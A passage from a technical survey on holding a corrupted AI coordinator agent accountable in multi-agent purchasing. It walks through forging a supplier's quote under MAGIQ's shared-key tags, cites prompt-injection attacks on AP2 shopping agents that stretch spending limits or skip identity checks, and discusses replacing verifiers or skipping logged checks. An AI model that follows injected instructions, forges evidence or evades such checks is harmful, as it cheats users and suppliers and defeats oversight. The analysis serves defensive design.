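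Sometimes several parties cause a failure together. If the coordinator invents a price for D and D confirms it when the buyer calls, neither could have passed the buyer's check alone. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) lets a verdict name a set of parties whose deviations jointly caused the failure. But two dishonest parties can communicate without the judge noticing, and *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), which uses the same causal approach, adds that no party sees the whole network. So a judge might catch D's false confirmation but never find out that the coordinator had asked for it.

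### Naming whoever stops the run

A corrupted participant that expects to be caught may stop taking part. In many protocols for joint computation, this can leave the others with no result and no idea whom to blame. In *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort*, Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas (2014) study a stronger guarantee, under which the honest participants either get a correct result or all agree on the identity of one corrupted participant. They can then exclude that participant and start again, so the adversary can spoil at most one run for each participant it controls.

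This agreement among participants may not convince an outsider. *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation* (Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues, 2022) addresses applications in which everyone, including outsiders, should be able to identify a malicious party.

MAGIQ's formal definition of accountability resembles identifiable abort, since the ideal functionality identifies an agent whose invalid message aborts a session. But the functionality for two-agent sessions also accepts a "terminate" message from the adversary, which ends the session with the latest answer and identifies nobody. A corrupted coordinator can use this message to end its session with B without being blamed.

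The functionality has no judge either, so the theorem does not establish what an outsider could verify. In Graf and colleagues' framework, a designer would add a judge to the functionality and specify what evidence it reads in the real protocol.

### What MAGIQ's evidence proves

Avizheh and colleagues also make the stronger claim that task messages are "publicly verifiably attributable" to the agent that sent them and to its user, but the published protocol does not achieve this.

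The coordinator signs only the opening message of the handshake. As printed, that message contains a random value, the coordinator's credentials and budgets, and its first token, but no request. B's agent signs nothing in the session, and B's owner signs only the end and length of B's hash chain. Every later message has a MAC under the session key k, which both agents hold. A corrupted coordinator can therefore forge B's quote.

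1. B answers the coordinator's second message with m = ("410 euros", s₈, b₄) and the tag MAC_k(m). Here s₈ is the coordinator's latest token and b₄ is B's.
2. The coordinator keeps both tokens and changes the words, giving m′ = ("470 euros", s₈, b₄).
3. It computes the tag MAC_k(m′) with its own copy of k.
4. It gives a judge m′, the new tag, the signature of B's owner, and the two random values r₁ and r₂ from the handshake.
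5. The judge computes k = H(r₁, r₂) and finds that the tag is valid. Hashing b₄ twice, with the session details, gives b₆, the value that B's owner signed. Every check succeeds.

B can bring its own record, in which the price is 410, and that record passes the same checks. Either B quoted 410 and the coordinator forged 470, or B quoted 470 and forged 410 after losing the order. The judge sees the same two documents in both cases, so any rule gives the same verdict in both, and a verdict that blames only one party would be wrong in one of them. A fair judge can therefore conclude at most dis(coordinator) ∨ dis(B).

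The token b₄ doesn't settle the dispute, because B would have revealed it with any answer. The judge also can't be sure of the key, because B never signs r₂. The coordinator could make up a different r₂ and compute new tags for the whole session.

B can use the same trick against the coordinator. Avizheh and colleagues argue for accountability using the example of a malicious agent that asks a harmless one to carry out a step in writing attack code. The harmless agent should be able to prove its innocence by showing the request. In the published protocol, it can show the request and a valid tag, but a prosecutor can answer that the harmless agent computed the tag itself. A dishonest B could also invent such a request and blame the buyer.

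Avizheh and colleagues justify their claim by citing each message's cryptographic link to a one-time token. That link is the MAC, so B and the coordinator can rely on it, but it proves nothing to anyone else. The encrypted channel underneath doesn't help, since they model its authentication as non-transferable. This flaw is in the protocol as they published it in May 2026, and a revision could fix it without changing the overall design.

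| What a judge can establish | Evidence | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator's key opened a session with B | The coordinator's signature on the opening message | Someone supplies the session identifier, which ties the first token to B |
| The Provider authorised the contact | The Provider's signature | The Provider is honest |
| The buyer allowed ten messages on this chain | The buyer's signature | None beyond secure signatures and hashing |
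| The coordinator released at least three tokens | The third token, which hashes forward to the signed end value | The seed of the chain was secret |
| What any request or answer said | None | |

The fourth row gives only a minimum because either side can withhold the latest tokens. Its condition also fails if implementers use the seed formula as printed, which has no secret key. None of the printed signatures covers a date, so the judge would need another source to establish when the session took place.

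### What it would cost to sign more

The agents could close this gap by signing each message with the keys they already have. Each signature would cover the session identifier, the message number, the text, and the last token from the other side. The coordinator's version with 470 would then not count as evidence without B's signature. If B had signed both 410 and 470 under the same message number, the judge could blame B.

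The agents need 12 signatures for six requests and six answers, which would take about 19 milliseconds at the speed Avizheh and colleagues measured for the user's signing step. Each signature in their scheme is about 2.7 kilobytes, so the signatures add about 32 kilobytes to the session, compared with 89 kilobytes for its setup. This overhead seems reasonable for evidence of what each side said.

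A cheaper option is to sign the whole conversation at the end. Both agents keep a running hash,

h_i = H(h_(i−1), m_i),

and exchange signatures on the last value. This needs only two signatures, but a corrupted coordinator can collect B's answers and leave without signing. B could refuse to answer each request until the coordinator has signed everything so far, but the coordinator would then be signing once per request again. B's last answer would still have no signed acknowledgement.

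Signing has a drawback for confidentiality. If the coordinator leaks B's signed quote to C, C can be sure that the price is genuine, whereas with a MAC, C would have to trust the coordinator. Some messaging protocols use MACs so that people can later deny what they wrote.

### Logs that others can replay

Signed messages show what B told the coordinator, but not whether the coordinator used it correctly. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that finds faulty computers in a network by comparing what each one did with what its program should have done.

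1. Each computer logs every message it sends or receives. Each log entry contains a hash of the one before.
2. With every message, the sender includes a signed hash of its latest entry, which commits it to the whole log up to that point.
3. Recipients forward these signed hashes to other computers, which act as the sender's witnesses.
4. The witnesses fetch the log, check it against the signed hashes, and run a reference copy of the program on the recorded inputs.
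5. If the copy sends different messages from the ones in the log, the log is evidence of a fault that anyone can check.

A coordinator that kept one log for the buyer and another for B would sign two conflicting hashes, which would be proof against it. Replay would also work well for a coordinator that only picks the lowest of three prices. The log would contain a signed price of 410 from B, and a reference copy of the coordinator run on that log would pick B as the cheapest, while the real coordinator would have reported C.

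PeerReview assumes that the program always does the same thing with the same inputs, but a coordinator built on a language model may not. If the replay recommended B and the log showed C, the cause could be corruption or chance. The witnesses also read everything in the log, including all three prices, so competing suppliers would be poor witnesses.

Graf and colleagues describe PeerReview as a second layer of defence for consensus protocols. The consensus protocol prevents disagreement while enough participants are honest. If it fails because too many are dishonest, PeerReview can still identify those responsible. A buyer could likewise combine logs with limits that B enforces.

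### Who is to blame for a hijacked coordinator?

Suppose the agents sign every message, and B has a signed request to help write attack code. The signature is valid, and the key belongs to the coordinator, whose name contains the buyer's identifier. But the idea may have come from D, which hid an instruction in its quote.

The formal definitions of accountability handle this case badly. If the coordinator's model follows D's instruction and the software around it works as written, the coordinator has not broken MAGIQ's protocol, which does not restrict the content of requests, so a judge who looks for deviations has nobody to blame. Fairness, as formally defined, protects only honest agents. If an adversary controls the coordinator completely, the verdict dis(coordinator) is true and therefore fair, even though the coordinator's owner is a victim.

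Avizheh and colleagues want to tie a malicious request to the malicious user behind it, who can then be held legally responsible. But their threat model assumes that all users are trusted and only agents can be corrupted, so in every case their theorem covers, the owner the evidence identifies did not intend the harm.

To shift the blame to D, the buyer would need D's signed quote containing the hidden instruction, and a record that the coordinator's model read it before sending the request. The buyer would also have to show that the instruction caused the request, perhaps by having an expert run the model many times with and without it. Signatures on every message would help an innocent owner as well as B. They help less if the instruction came from a web page, which nobody signed and may have changed since. The record of what the model read is stored on the coordinator's host, where a dishonest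 operator could fabricate evidence of a hijacking.

There is a good case for holding the owner responsible anyway. The owner chose the coordinator, gave it authority and benefits from its work, and is often the only person B can identify, though today B can't always identify even the owner. Kochar and colleagues warn of an "accountability vacuum" when agents further down the chain don't know the user. They add that deployers and regulators need to see which agent acted, and for whom, to assign responsibility. If "my agent was hijacked" were a complete defence, dishonest owners would all use it, and B could rarely disprove it. Responsibility also gives owners a reason to set tight limits on the coordinator.

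One argument against making the owner pay is that the owner may have little control over the coordinator. A buyer who rents a coordinator from a company can't inspect its model or memory, and usually can't tell a false report from a true one. Making the buyer pay doesn't deter D, and could reward D if the buyer is a competitor. The company that runs the coordinator is better placed to prevent a hijacking, but MAGIQ's evidence doesn't identify that company. The coordinator's credentials include a network address, which may lead to the host, but nothing about who supplies the model.

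One reasonable compromise is for the owner to compensate B first and then recover the money from the operator or D. This fits the evidence, because B can prove whose agent sent the request, and the owner is better placed than B to get the logs that show why the agent sent it. The arrangement is harder to justify when the owner is a private person who can't afford a long dispute with the operator, in which case the operator should probably pay first.

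### Disputes over missing messages

Suppose the coordinator tells the buyer that B never answered, and B insists that it quoted 410. The coordinator may have suppressed the quote, B may have refused to give one, or the network may have lost it. In all three cases, the judge has no message to examine. Even the verdict dis(coordinator) ∨ dis(B) could be unfair, because both agents may be honest if the network lost the quote.

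The tokens give B limited evidence that it replied, because an honest coordinator sends its next request only after checking B's last reply. If B can produce the coordinator's third token, the coordinator can't credibly claim that B ignored its first two messages, provided the seed of the coordinator's chain was secret. But no later token acknowledges B's final answer, which is the reply that matters when the coordinator wants only a price.

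Refusals are equally hard to prove. MAGIQ specifies neither a MAC nor a signature for B's reply that its quota is exhausted, so the coordinator could fake that reply. B could sign its refusals, as in Figuera's design, where services can issue a signed receipt with the status "denied". Signing protects a supplier that wants to cooperate, but one that wants to harm the buyer can refuse without signing anything.

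Deadlines in a public log could settle more of these disputes. The coordinator would have to publish its signed request, encrypted for B, by two o'clock, and B would have to publish a signed answer or refusal by three. If the log contains no request, the coordinator is at fault, and if it contains a request but no reply, B is. The judge doesn't need to know what happened on the connection between the coordinator and B. This works only if both can reliably reach the log, and it adds work for every supplier on every request.

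PeerReview treats silence more cautiously. If a computer fails to acknowledge a message, the sender gives the message to that computer's witnesses, who demand a response. They list the computer as suspected until it responds, so a computer that was merely slow can clear itself. They list it as exposed only when they have proof of a fault.

Repeated missing answers are stronger evidence than a single one. If B normally fails to answer 2% of requests, the chance that it misses five or more out of 20 is about 1 in 26,000. A buyer whose coordinator reports five missing answers from B in 20 tasks can be fairly sure this is not bad luck. But the buyer can't tell from the count whether the coordinator is hiding B's quotes or B is ignoring this particular coordinator.

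## Can a system be built so that the coordinator cannot act or answer alone?

If a buyer overpays by 45 euros because the coordinator lied, proving the lie a month later doesn't prevent the loss. To prevent it, designers can take power away from the coordinator. The coordinator can act in the buyer's name, for example by placing an order, and it also writes the answer the buyer receives. Its authority to act is easier to remove, because whoever carries out an action can first check that the buyer wants it.

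### Tasks that the user signs

Suppose the buyer's own software signs a short form before the coordinator starts work. The form gives a task number, the part, the quantity, the delivery date and a deadline for quotes. The coordinator has to attach it to every request, and ordinary code at B checks the signature and compares the form with the request. If the form allows two weeks for delivery, a coordinator that asks about next-day delivery gets a refusal instead of a quote of 470. If B also answers each task number only once, the coordinator can't ask five times and report the highest price.

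MAGIQ could add this with little extra work, because the buyer's software already signs budgets for each task. But the task has to be described in fixed fields. If the buyer asks for "a reliable supplier", ordinary code at B can't determine which questions serve that task, and if B used a language model instead, the model would be judging text that the coordinator wrote.

The form also shouldn't tell B that the buyer would pay 500 euros. The buyer can sign a hash of each field combined with a random number, so that the coordinator can show a supplier some fields and hide the others.

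### Payment mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, applies this idea to purchases. Google has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that is developing specifications for purchases by agents.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls the coordinator a shopping agent and treats it as a potential attacker. The user approves purchases on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model. If the user is present, a purchase works as follows.

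1. The merchant signs the checkout, which lists the items and the price.
2. The shopping agent drafts a Checkout Mandate, which authorises the purchase, and a Payment Mandate, which authorises the payment. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout.
3. The trusted surface shows them to the user and obtains a signature on each.
4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential.
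5. The merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the checkout it signed. Its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to the same checkout.
6. The shopping agent receives signed receipts for the checkout and the payment, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

A corrupted coordinator therefore can't get approval for 455 euros and then pay 520. But it can hide B's quote and submit C's checkout for approval to the buyer, who sees that the price and supplier are genuine and signs.

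A user who won't be present signs "open" mandates in advance. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, these can restrict the payee and the amount and set a total budget for repeated purchases. An open mandate contains the agent's public key. The agent later signs the final mandates itself, and the merchant and credential provider check them against the limits.

If the buyer sets a limit of 500 euros and names B, C and D as payees, a corrupted coordinator can order from C at 455 but not from D at 520. It can cost the buyer at most 90 euros on one purchase, by conspiring with a supplier that charges the full 500 for a part B sells at 410.

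Preventing a second purchase is harder. AP2 forbids the shopping agent from presenting another open mandate until it has a rejection receipt for the last one, but a corrupted coordinator can ignore this rule and could order from both B and C under one mandate. Neither supplier would see the other's order. The credential provider sees both payments, so it can refuse the second if it keeps a record. The same online check would fix MAGIQ's reusable signing keys.

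### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

AP2 protects a purchase only after the shopping agent has chosen it. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested AP2's earlier version 0.1 by hiding an instruction in a product description. The agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranked that product first in all 10 trials, and in 6 the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. The mandates stayed valid throughout. The model dates from 2025, so the rate is weak evidence about current models.

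The limits can also be wrong. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight high in at least one type of deployment. No complete public deployment existed, so they built a testbed. In one attack, a malicious merchant gets $80 from a user who wants to spend at most $50 on a camera.

1. A software update has loosened the prompt of the sub-agent that compares proposed limits with the user's request. It now accepts a higher limit if the explanation sounds plausible.
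2. The merchant's catalogue says that a $50 purchase may need $80 of "headroom".
3. The merchant's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The shopping agent copies this into the open mandate.
4. The trusted surface describes a camera expected to cost $50, with some headroom. The user approves.
5. The merchant charges $80, which the signed limit allows.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, point out a missing payee restriction, and reject any maximum above the user's own limit. That last check works against a corrupted coordinator only if the trusted surface gets the limit directly from the user, because otherwise the coordinator can report that the user said 80.

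A check also fails if it relies on something the coordinator wrote. In AP2's reference implementation, the shopping agent fills in an unsigned field about fraud risk. Aviv and colleagues used that field to claim that an extra identity check had already happened, and the payment side skipped the real one.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* found 40 new inconsistencies across the four protocols it examined, 10 of them in AP2. In one, the function that verifies a chain of payment mandates compares the final checkout with the expected one only if the calling program supplies the expected value, so a careless developer can leave the check out. In another, the code that checks for permitted payees compares names and websites if a merchant's identifier is empty, and an impostor can copy both. These weaknesses are in AP2's published code, and other parts of a real payment system might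 still catch them.

### A policy check outside the models

Most actions aren't purchases, and no user wants to sign every database query. The executing party can instead apply a fixed policy to every request. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested such a policy in a system with four agents. A Supervisor passes each task to a Researcher, which gathers information, then to a Validator, which approves or rejects the action, and then to an Executor, which carries it out on a database of email records.

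The Executor makes two checks in ordinary code. It requires a token from the Validator that is authenticated with a shared secret and valid for one task and one use. It also looks up the proposed action in a policy that lists which actions may touch which data.

Safin and colleagues ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each. In one attack, they replaced the Validator with a routine that approved everything. In the other, they gave the Researcher a document containing a fabricated approval.

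| Attack | Checks at the Executor | Unsafe actions carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced Validator | None | 100% | 0% |
| Replaced Validator | Token and policy | 0% | 0% |
| Fabricated approval | None | 0% | 59.3% |
| Fabricated approval | Token and policy | 0% | 49.1% |

The fabricated approval never led to an unsafe action, but it made the Validator reject about half of the safe tasks. Adding a model call to remove such claims before the Validator read them reduced that share to 7.4%.

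The replaced Validator also had the shared secret, so it could make valid tokens, and a token was then little evidence of who had approved an action. In a single run of the 60 tasks, the token check alone worked no better than no check, and the policy alone worked as well as both together. Safin and colleagues discuss weaker attackers but report results only for one with the secret, so they did not measure how much the token helps against an attacker without the secret.

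The 0% is less impressive than it looks because the policy in the main tests came from the same labels that defined which tasks were unsafe, so it could hardly fail. Safin and colleagues also wrote a policy without using the labels. It also blocked every unsafe action, but it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks.

They also never corrupted the Supervisor, the coordinator here, which is a fixed program that calls the other agents in a set order and has no model to mislead. The result should still carry over to a corrupted coordinator, because the Executor ignores everyone's reasoning and looks only at the proposed action. But a policy that allows orders of up to 500 euros from B, C and D also allows the order from C.

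AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration* gives cloud customers similar advice, which is to sign messages between agents and narrow the orchestrator's permissions.

### Can a coordinator check itself?

*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) makes the separation of acting and checking a general rule. Each operation has a written contract and its own verifier, and no agent may both act and verify. ElBendary argues that a compromised coordinator therefore can't approve its own actions or suppress a verdict, and considers three ways it might try.

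- It might verify its own action, but the rules give that job to another agent.
- It might replace the verifier. A replacement with a different contract has the wrong hash, which triggers an alarm. A replacement with the right contract, running as fixed code, makes the same checks as the original.
- It might skip the verification, but this leaves a gap in the log that later checks can find.

The argument about replacement doesn't work because ElBendary assumes that the replacement verifier follows the architecture's rules. An adversary's verifier can present the right hash and then approve everything. The coordinator must therefore be unable to install verifiers at all. ElBendary requires every installation to be traceable to a person or company, which helps to find a culprit afterwards but doesn't block the installation.

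The argument about skipping depends on a log that no agent can alter, as ElBendary acknowledges. Somebody also has to read the log. If the coordinator decides which checks run next, it can skip the one that would have found a missing entry. The executing party should therefore read the log itself and refuse to act if anything is missing.

ElBendary gives reasoned arguments for the design but no formal proof or prototype. The design looks most useful for rules that ordinary code can check, such as "the recommended price is the lowest of the signed quotes". It leaves questions such as whether B really delivers late to a separate layer of models, and does not guarantee their answers.

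### Several coordinators and a vote

None of these checks makes the report true. The buyer can weaken a coordinator's control of the answer by giving the same task to several coordinators and accepting the answer that enough of them return.

How many coordinators the buyer needs depends on who counts the votes. If the buyer's own software counts them, 2f + 1 coordinators are enough to tolerate f corrupted ones. With three coordinators, one of them corrupted, any two matching reports include at least one from an honest coordinator. The two honest coordinators' reports will match if they reach the same answer.

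If the coordinators have to agree, for example on how much of a shared budget remains, the system needs 3f + 1 of them to tolerate f faulty ones. This is the usual requirement for Byzantine agreement, in which a faulty machine may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different machines.

1. Of n machines, f may be corrupted and stay silent. The others therefore can't wait for more than n − f votes.
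2. Any two groups of n − f voters have at least (n − f) + (n − f) − n = n − 2f members in common.
3. Up to f of these common members may be corrupted and vote differently in each group.
4. To keep the two groups from reaching opposite decisions, at least one common member must be honest. This requires n − 2f > f, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

With three machines and one corrupted, two groups of two may have only the corrupted machine in common. It can vote for B in one group and C in the other, so the two groups can reach different decisions. With four machines and one corrupted, any two groups of three share at least two members, so at least one shared member is honest and votes the same way in both.

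Voting among three coordinators takes three sets of model runs, and each supplier has to answer three times. The two honest coordinators may also disagree. If B's agent quotes 410 to one and 470 to the other, the corrupted coordinator can cast the deciding vote. B can prevent this by storing its first answer to each signed task and giving the same answer each time the task is sent.

The bigger problem is that the coordinators may fail together. Suppose D's quote contains a hidden instruction that fools a coordinator's model 10% of the time. If three coordinators fail independently, the chance that at least two are fooled is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If all three run the same model and read the same quote, they may well be fooled on the same occasions, which would keep the chance close to 10%. Adding more copies doesn't help, because a system of 3f + 1 machines is protected only if no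 more than f of them fail.

Coordinators that run on models from different companies should fail together less often, though a malicious instruction that works on one model may work on others. The three coordinators also need different operators, because a dishonest host that runs all of them controls every vote.

### Direct replies and a step the buyer can check

Suppliers can also bypass the coordinator by replying directly to the buyer's software. The signed task can include a reply address, so the coordinator can't substitute its own. The coordinator still finds suppliers and writes requests, but it can't change or drop B's price of 410, which goes straight to the buyer. If the coordinator asks B five times, the buyer receives all five replies, but the coordinator can still fail to ask B at all.

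This gives more protection than signed quotes, which the coordinator can withhold. But it requires the buyer's software to be reachable while suppliers are answering, and someone other than the coordinator to combine the answers. If the buyer uses a model to compare long contracts, that model could follow instructions hidden in them.

If the combining step takes a lot of computation, the coordinator can supply a cryptographic proof that it did the work correctly. Let F be the agreed program and q₁ to q₃ the signed quotes. The proof shows that the result is

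y = F(q₁, q₂, q₃)

and that all three signatures are valid, and the buyer can verify it much faster than running F. Leaving out B is still possible, because F(455, 520) = 455 is also a correct computation with valid signatures. The buyer therefore has to fix the list of suppliers in the statement to be proved. Such proofs suit sorting and arithmetic. For a language model, making one generally takes far more computation than running the model, and it would show only that this model wrote the summary, which may still be misleading.

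Another party could repeat the computation instead. This takes less computation than producing a proof, but it works well only if F always gives the same result for the same quotes.

### Attested hardware

Attested hardware reduces the power of the coordinator's operator. When the coordinator's program starts in a protected part of the processor, the processor computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The buyer checks that this hash matches the hash of a program that someone they trust has examined. The processor's signature also covers a new public key, whose private half never leaves the protected memory, so a report signed with the private key must have come from that program.

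The operator can no longer edit the prompt, swap the model or copy the keys, as long as the hardware is secure. The buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever examined the program. The slowdown for language models is small.

But the hash covers only the program, not the data it reads. If D hides an instruction in its quote, the attestation is genuine and the software runs exactly as its developers wrote it, but the report recommends D. Attestation is therefore more convincing for a small program that picks the lowest signed price than for a language model that compares suppliers.

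The operator still controls the network and the power supply. It can block the connection to B, and the honest program will then report that B didn't answer. The operator may also be able to restart the program from an old saved state that has no record of the single-use keys used since. To prevent this, the hardware needs a counter that the operator can't turn back.

### The price of replication, measured on SAGA's Provider

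Laws and colleagues measured the overhead of not trusting a central service. They ran 16 attacks in six categories from a corrupted Provider in SAGA. The table's last column adds the closest equivalent for a corrupted coordinator.

| What the corrupted Provider does | Attacks run | Closest equivalent for a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps valid users or agents out, for example by discarding a registration and confirming it anyway | 2 | Ignores the buyer's task and reports that it is done |
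| Admits users without checking who they are | 1 | Presents an impostor as a supplier |
| Reveals private data, such as passwords and email addresses | 2 | Tells B that the buyer would pay 500 |
| Blocks owners from managing their agents, for example by ignoring an order to shut one down | 2 | Carries on after the buyer cancels |
| Allows forbidden contacts | 4 | Sends the task to a supplier the buyer has excluded |
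| Blocks permitted contacts | 5 | Never asks B |

They then tested four defences.

| Defence | How it works | Performance compared with ordinary SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Full replication | Replicas must agree on every change | About 1% of the throughput |
| Monitoring | A separate program compares incoming requests with changes in the database | About 95% of the throughput |
| Auditing | Agent owners send test requests with known correct answers | About 85% of the throughput |
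| Hybrid | Only the part of the registry with the most sensitive agents uses full replication | As little as twice the latency |

Full replication is the only one of the four that prevents attacks on integrity and availability throughout the system. It is slow largely because every replica must exchange messages with every other, so the number of messages grows with the square of the number of replicas. The 1% comes from tests that replicated only the database. Replicating the program that makes the decisions would presumably slow the system further, although software built for the purpose might be faster than the general database used in those tests.

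Each task can have a short wait even when throughput is low. In a test with machines on three continents, full replication took about 2.5 seconds, while the language models spent 8 to 34 seconds on the same tasks. A small group of agents with valuable data could probably accept the low throughput, but a registry serving millions could not.

The hybrid's figure is an average over ten parts of the registry, only one of which uses full replication. Agents in that part still wait the full time.

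In the tests, monitoring detected every attack after a short delay. It relies on the cloud operator to run the monitor and supply complete logs, so it protects against a hacked Provider but not a dishonest operator.

Auditing needs no special access. An owner can register two agents that may not contact each other and see whether the Provider connects them anyway. If each cycle lasts δ seconds and contains m checks, and the Provider cheats on a share α of all requests, the expected time to detection is

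δ / (1 − (1 − α)^m),

provided that every check notices when the Provider cheats on it. With three checks every 15 seconds, this is about 23 seconds if the Provider cheats on 30% of requests, and about eight minutes if it cheats on 1%. But the formula assumes that the Provider picks its victims at random. A Provider that cheats only one particular customer may never touch the test agents.

A buyer could audit a coordinator in the same way by setting up a test supplier with the lowest price and checking whether the report names it. This would expose a coordinator that always favours C, but probably not one that favours C only on a single large order.

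The performance figures apply less well to coordinators. A Provider gives the same correct answer to the same request every time, so replicas can compare their results exactly. Honest coordinators may word their reports differently or weigh three contracts differently, so voting requires some way to decide which reports match. Resource use also differs, because a group of coordinators would use far more computing resources to run models than to exchange votes.

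The limit on confidentiality still applies. Laws and colleagues point out that agreement between replicas doesn't control what each replica reveals. If three coordinators all know B's price, an adversary has three chances to leak it to C.

### Which moves each design stops

A buyer can combine several of these designs. If the buyer wants three price quotes, a signed task, direct replies and a list of expected suppliers together stop or expose most of the seven moves, with little overhead. If the buyer wants a judgment about three contracts, a vote is the only design in the table that can correct a misled coordinator, and it works only if the other voters weren't misled too.

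| Design | Moves it stops | What the buyer relies on instead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed task | Changing the question, and choosing among repeated answers if suppliers answer each task once | The suppliers' checks | The task has to fit on a form |
| AP2 mandates | None in the report, but they block purchases outside the signed terms | The trusted surface, the merchant and the credential provider | The user has to read and approve the terms |
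| Policy check by the executing party | None in the report, but it blocks forbidden actions | Whoever writes and applies the policy | Someone has to write the policy in advance |
| Vote among 2f + 1 coordinators | All seven, if at most f are corrupted or misled and the others agree | Coordinators that fail independently | Three times the model runs and supplier requests for f = 1 |
| Direct replies to the buyer | Altering, inventing or dropping an answer, and choosing among repeated answers | The suppliers' keys and the buyer's own software | The buyer's software has to be reachable and combine the answers |
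| Recomputing or proving the combining step | Misleading synthesis, if a fixed rule decides | Signed quotes and a list of expected suppliers | Little for a simple rule, a great deal for a language model |
| Attested hardware | Altering, inventing, changing the question, choosing among repeated answers and misleading synthesis, if the operator is to blame and not a misled model | The chip's manufacturer and whoever examined the program | Special hardware and a small slowdown |
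| Auditing with test tasks | None, but it can expose a coordinator that cheats often | The coordinator's inability to recognise a test | Extra tasks |
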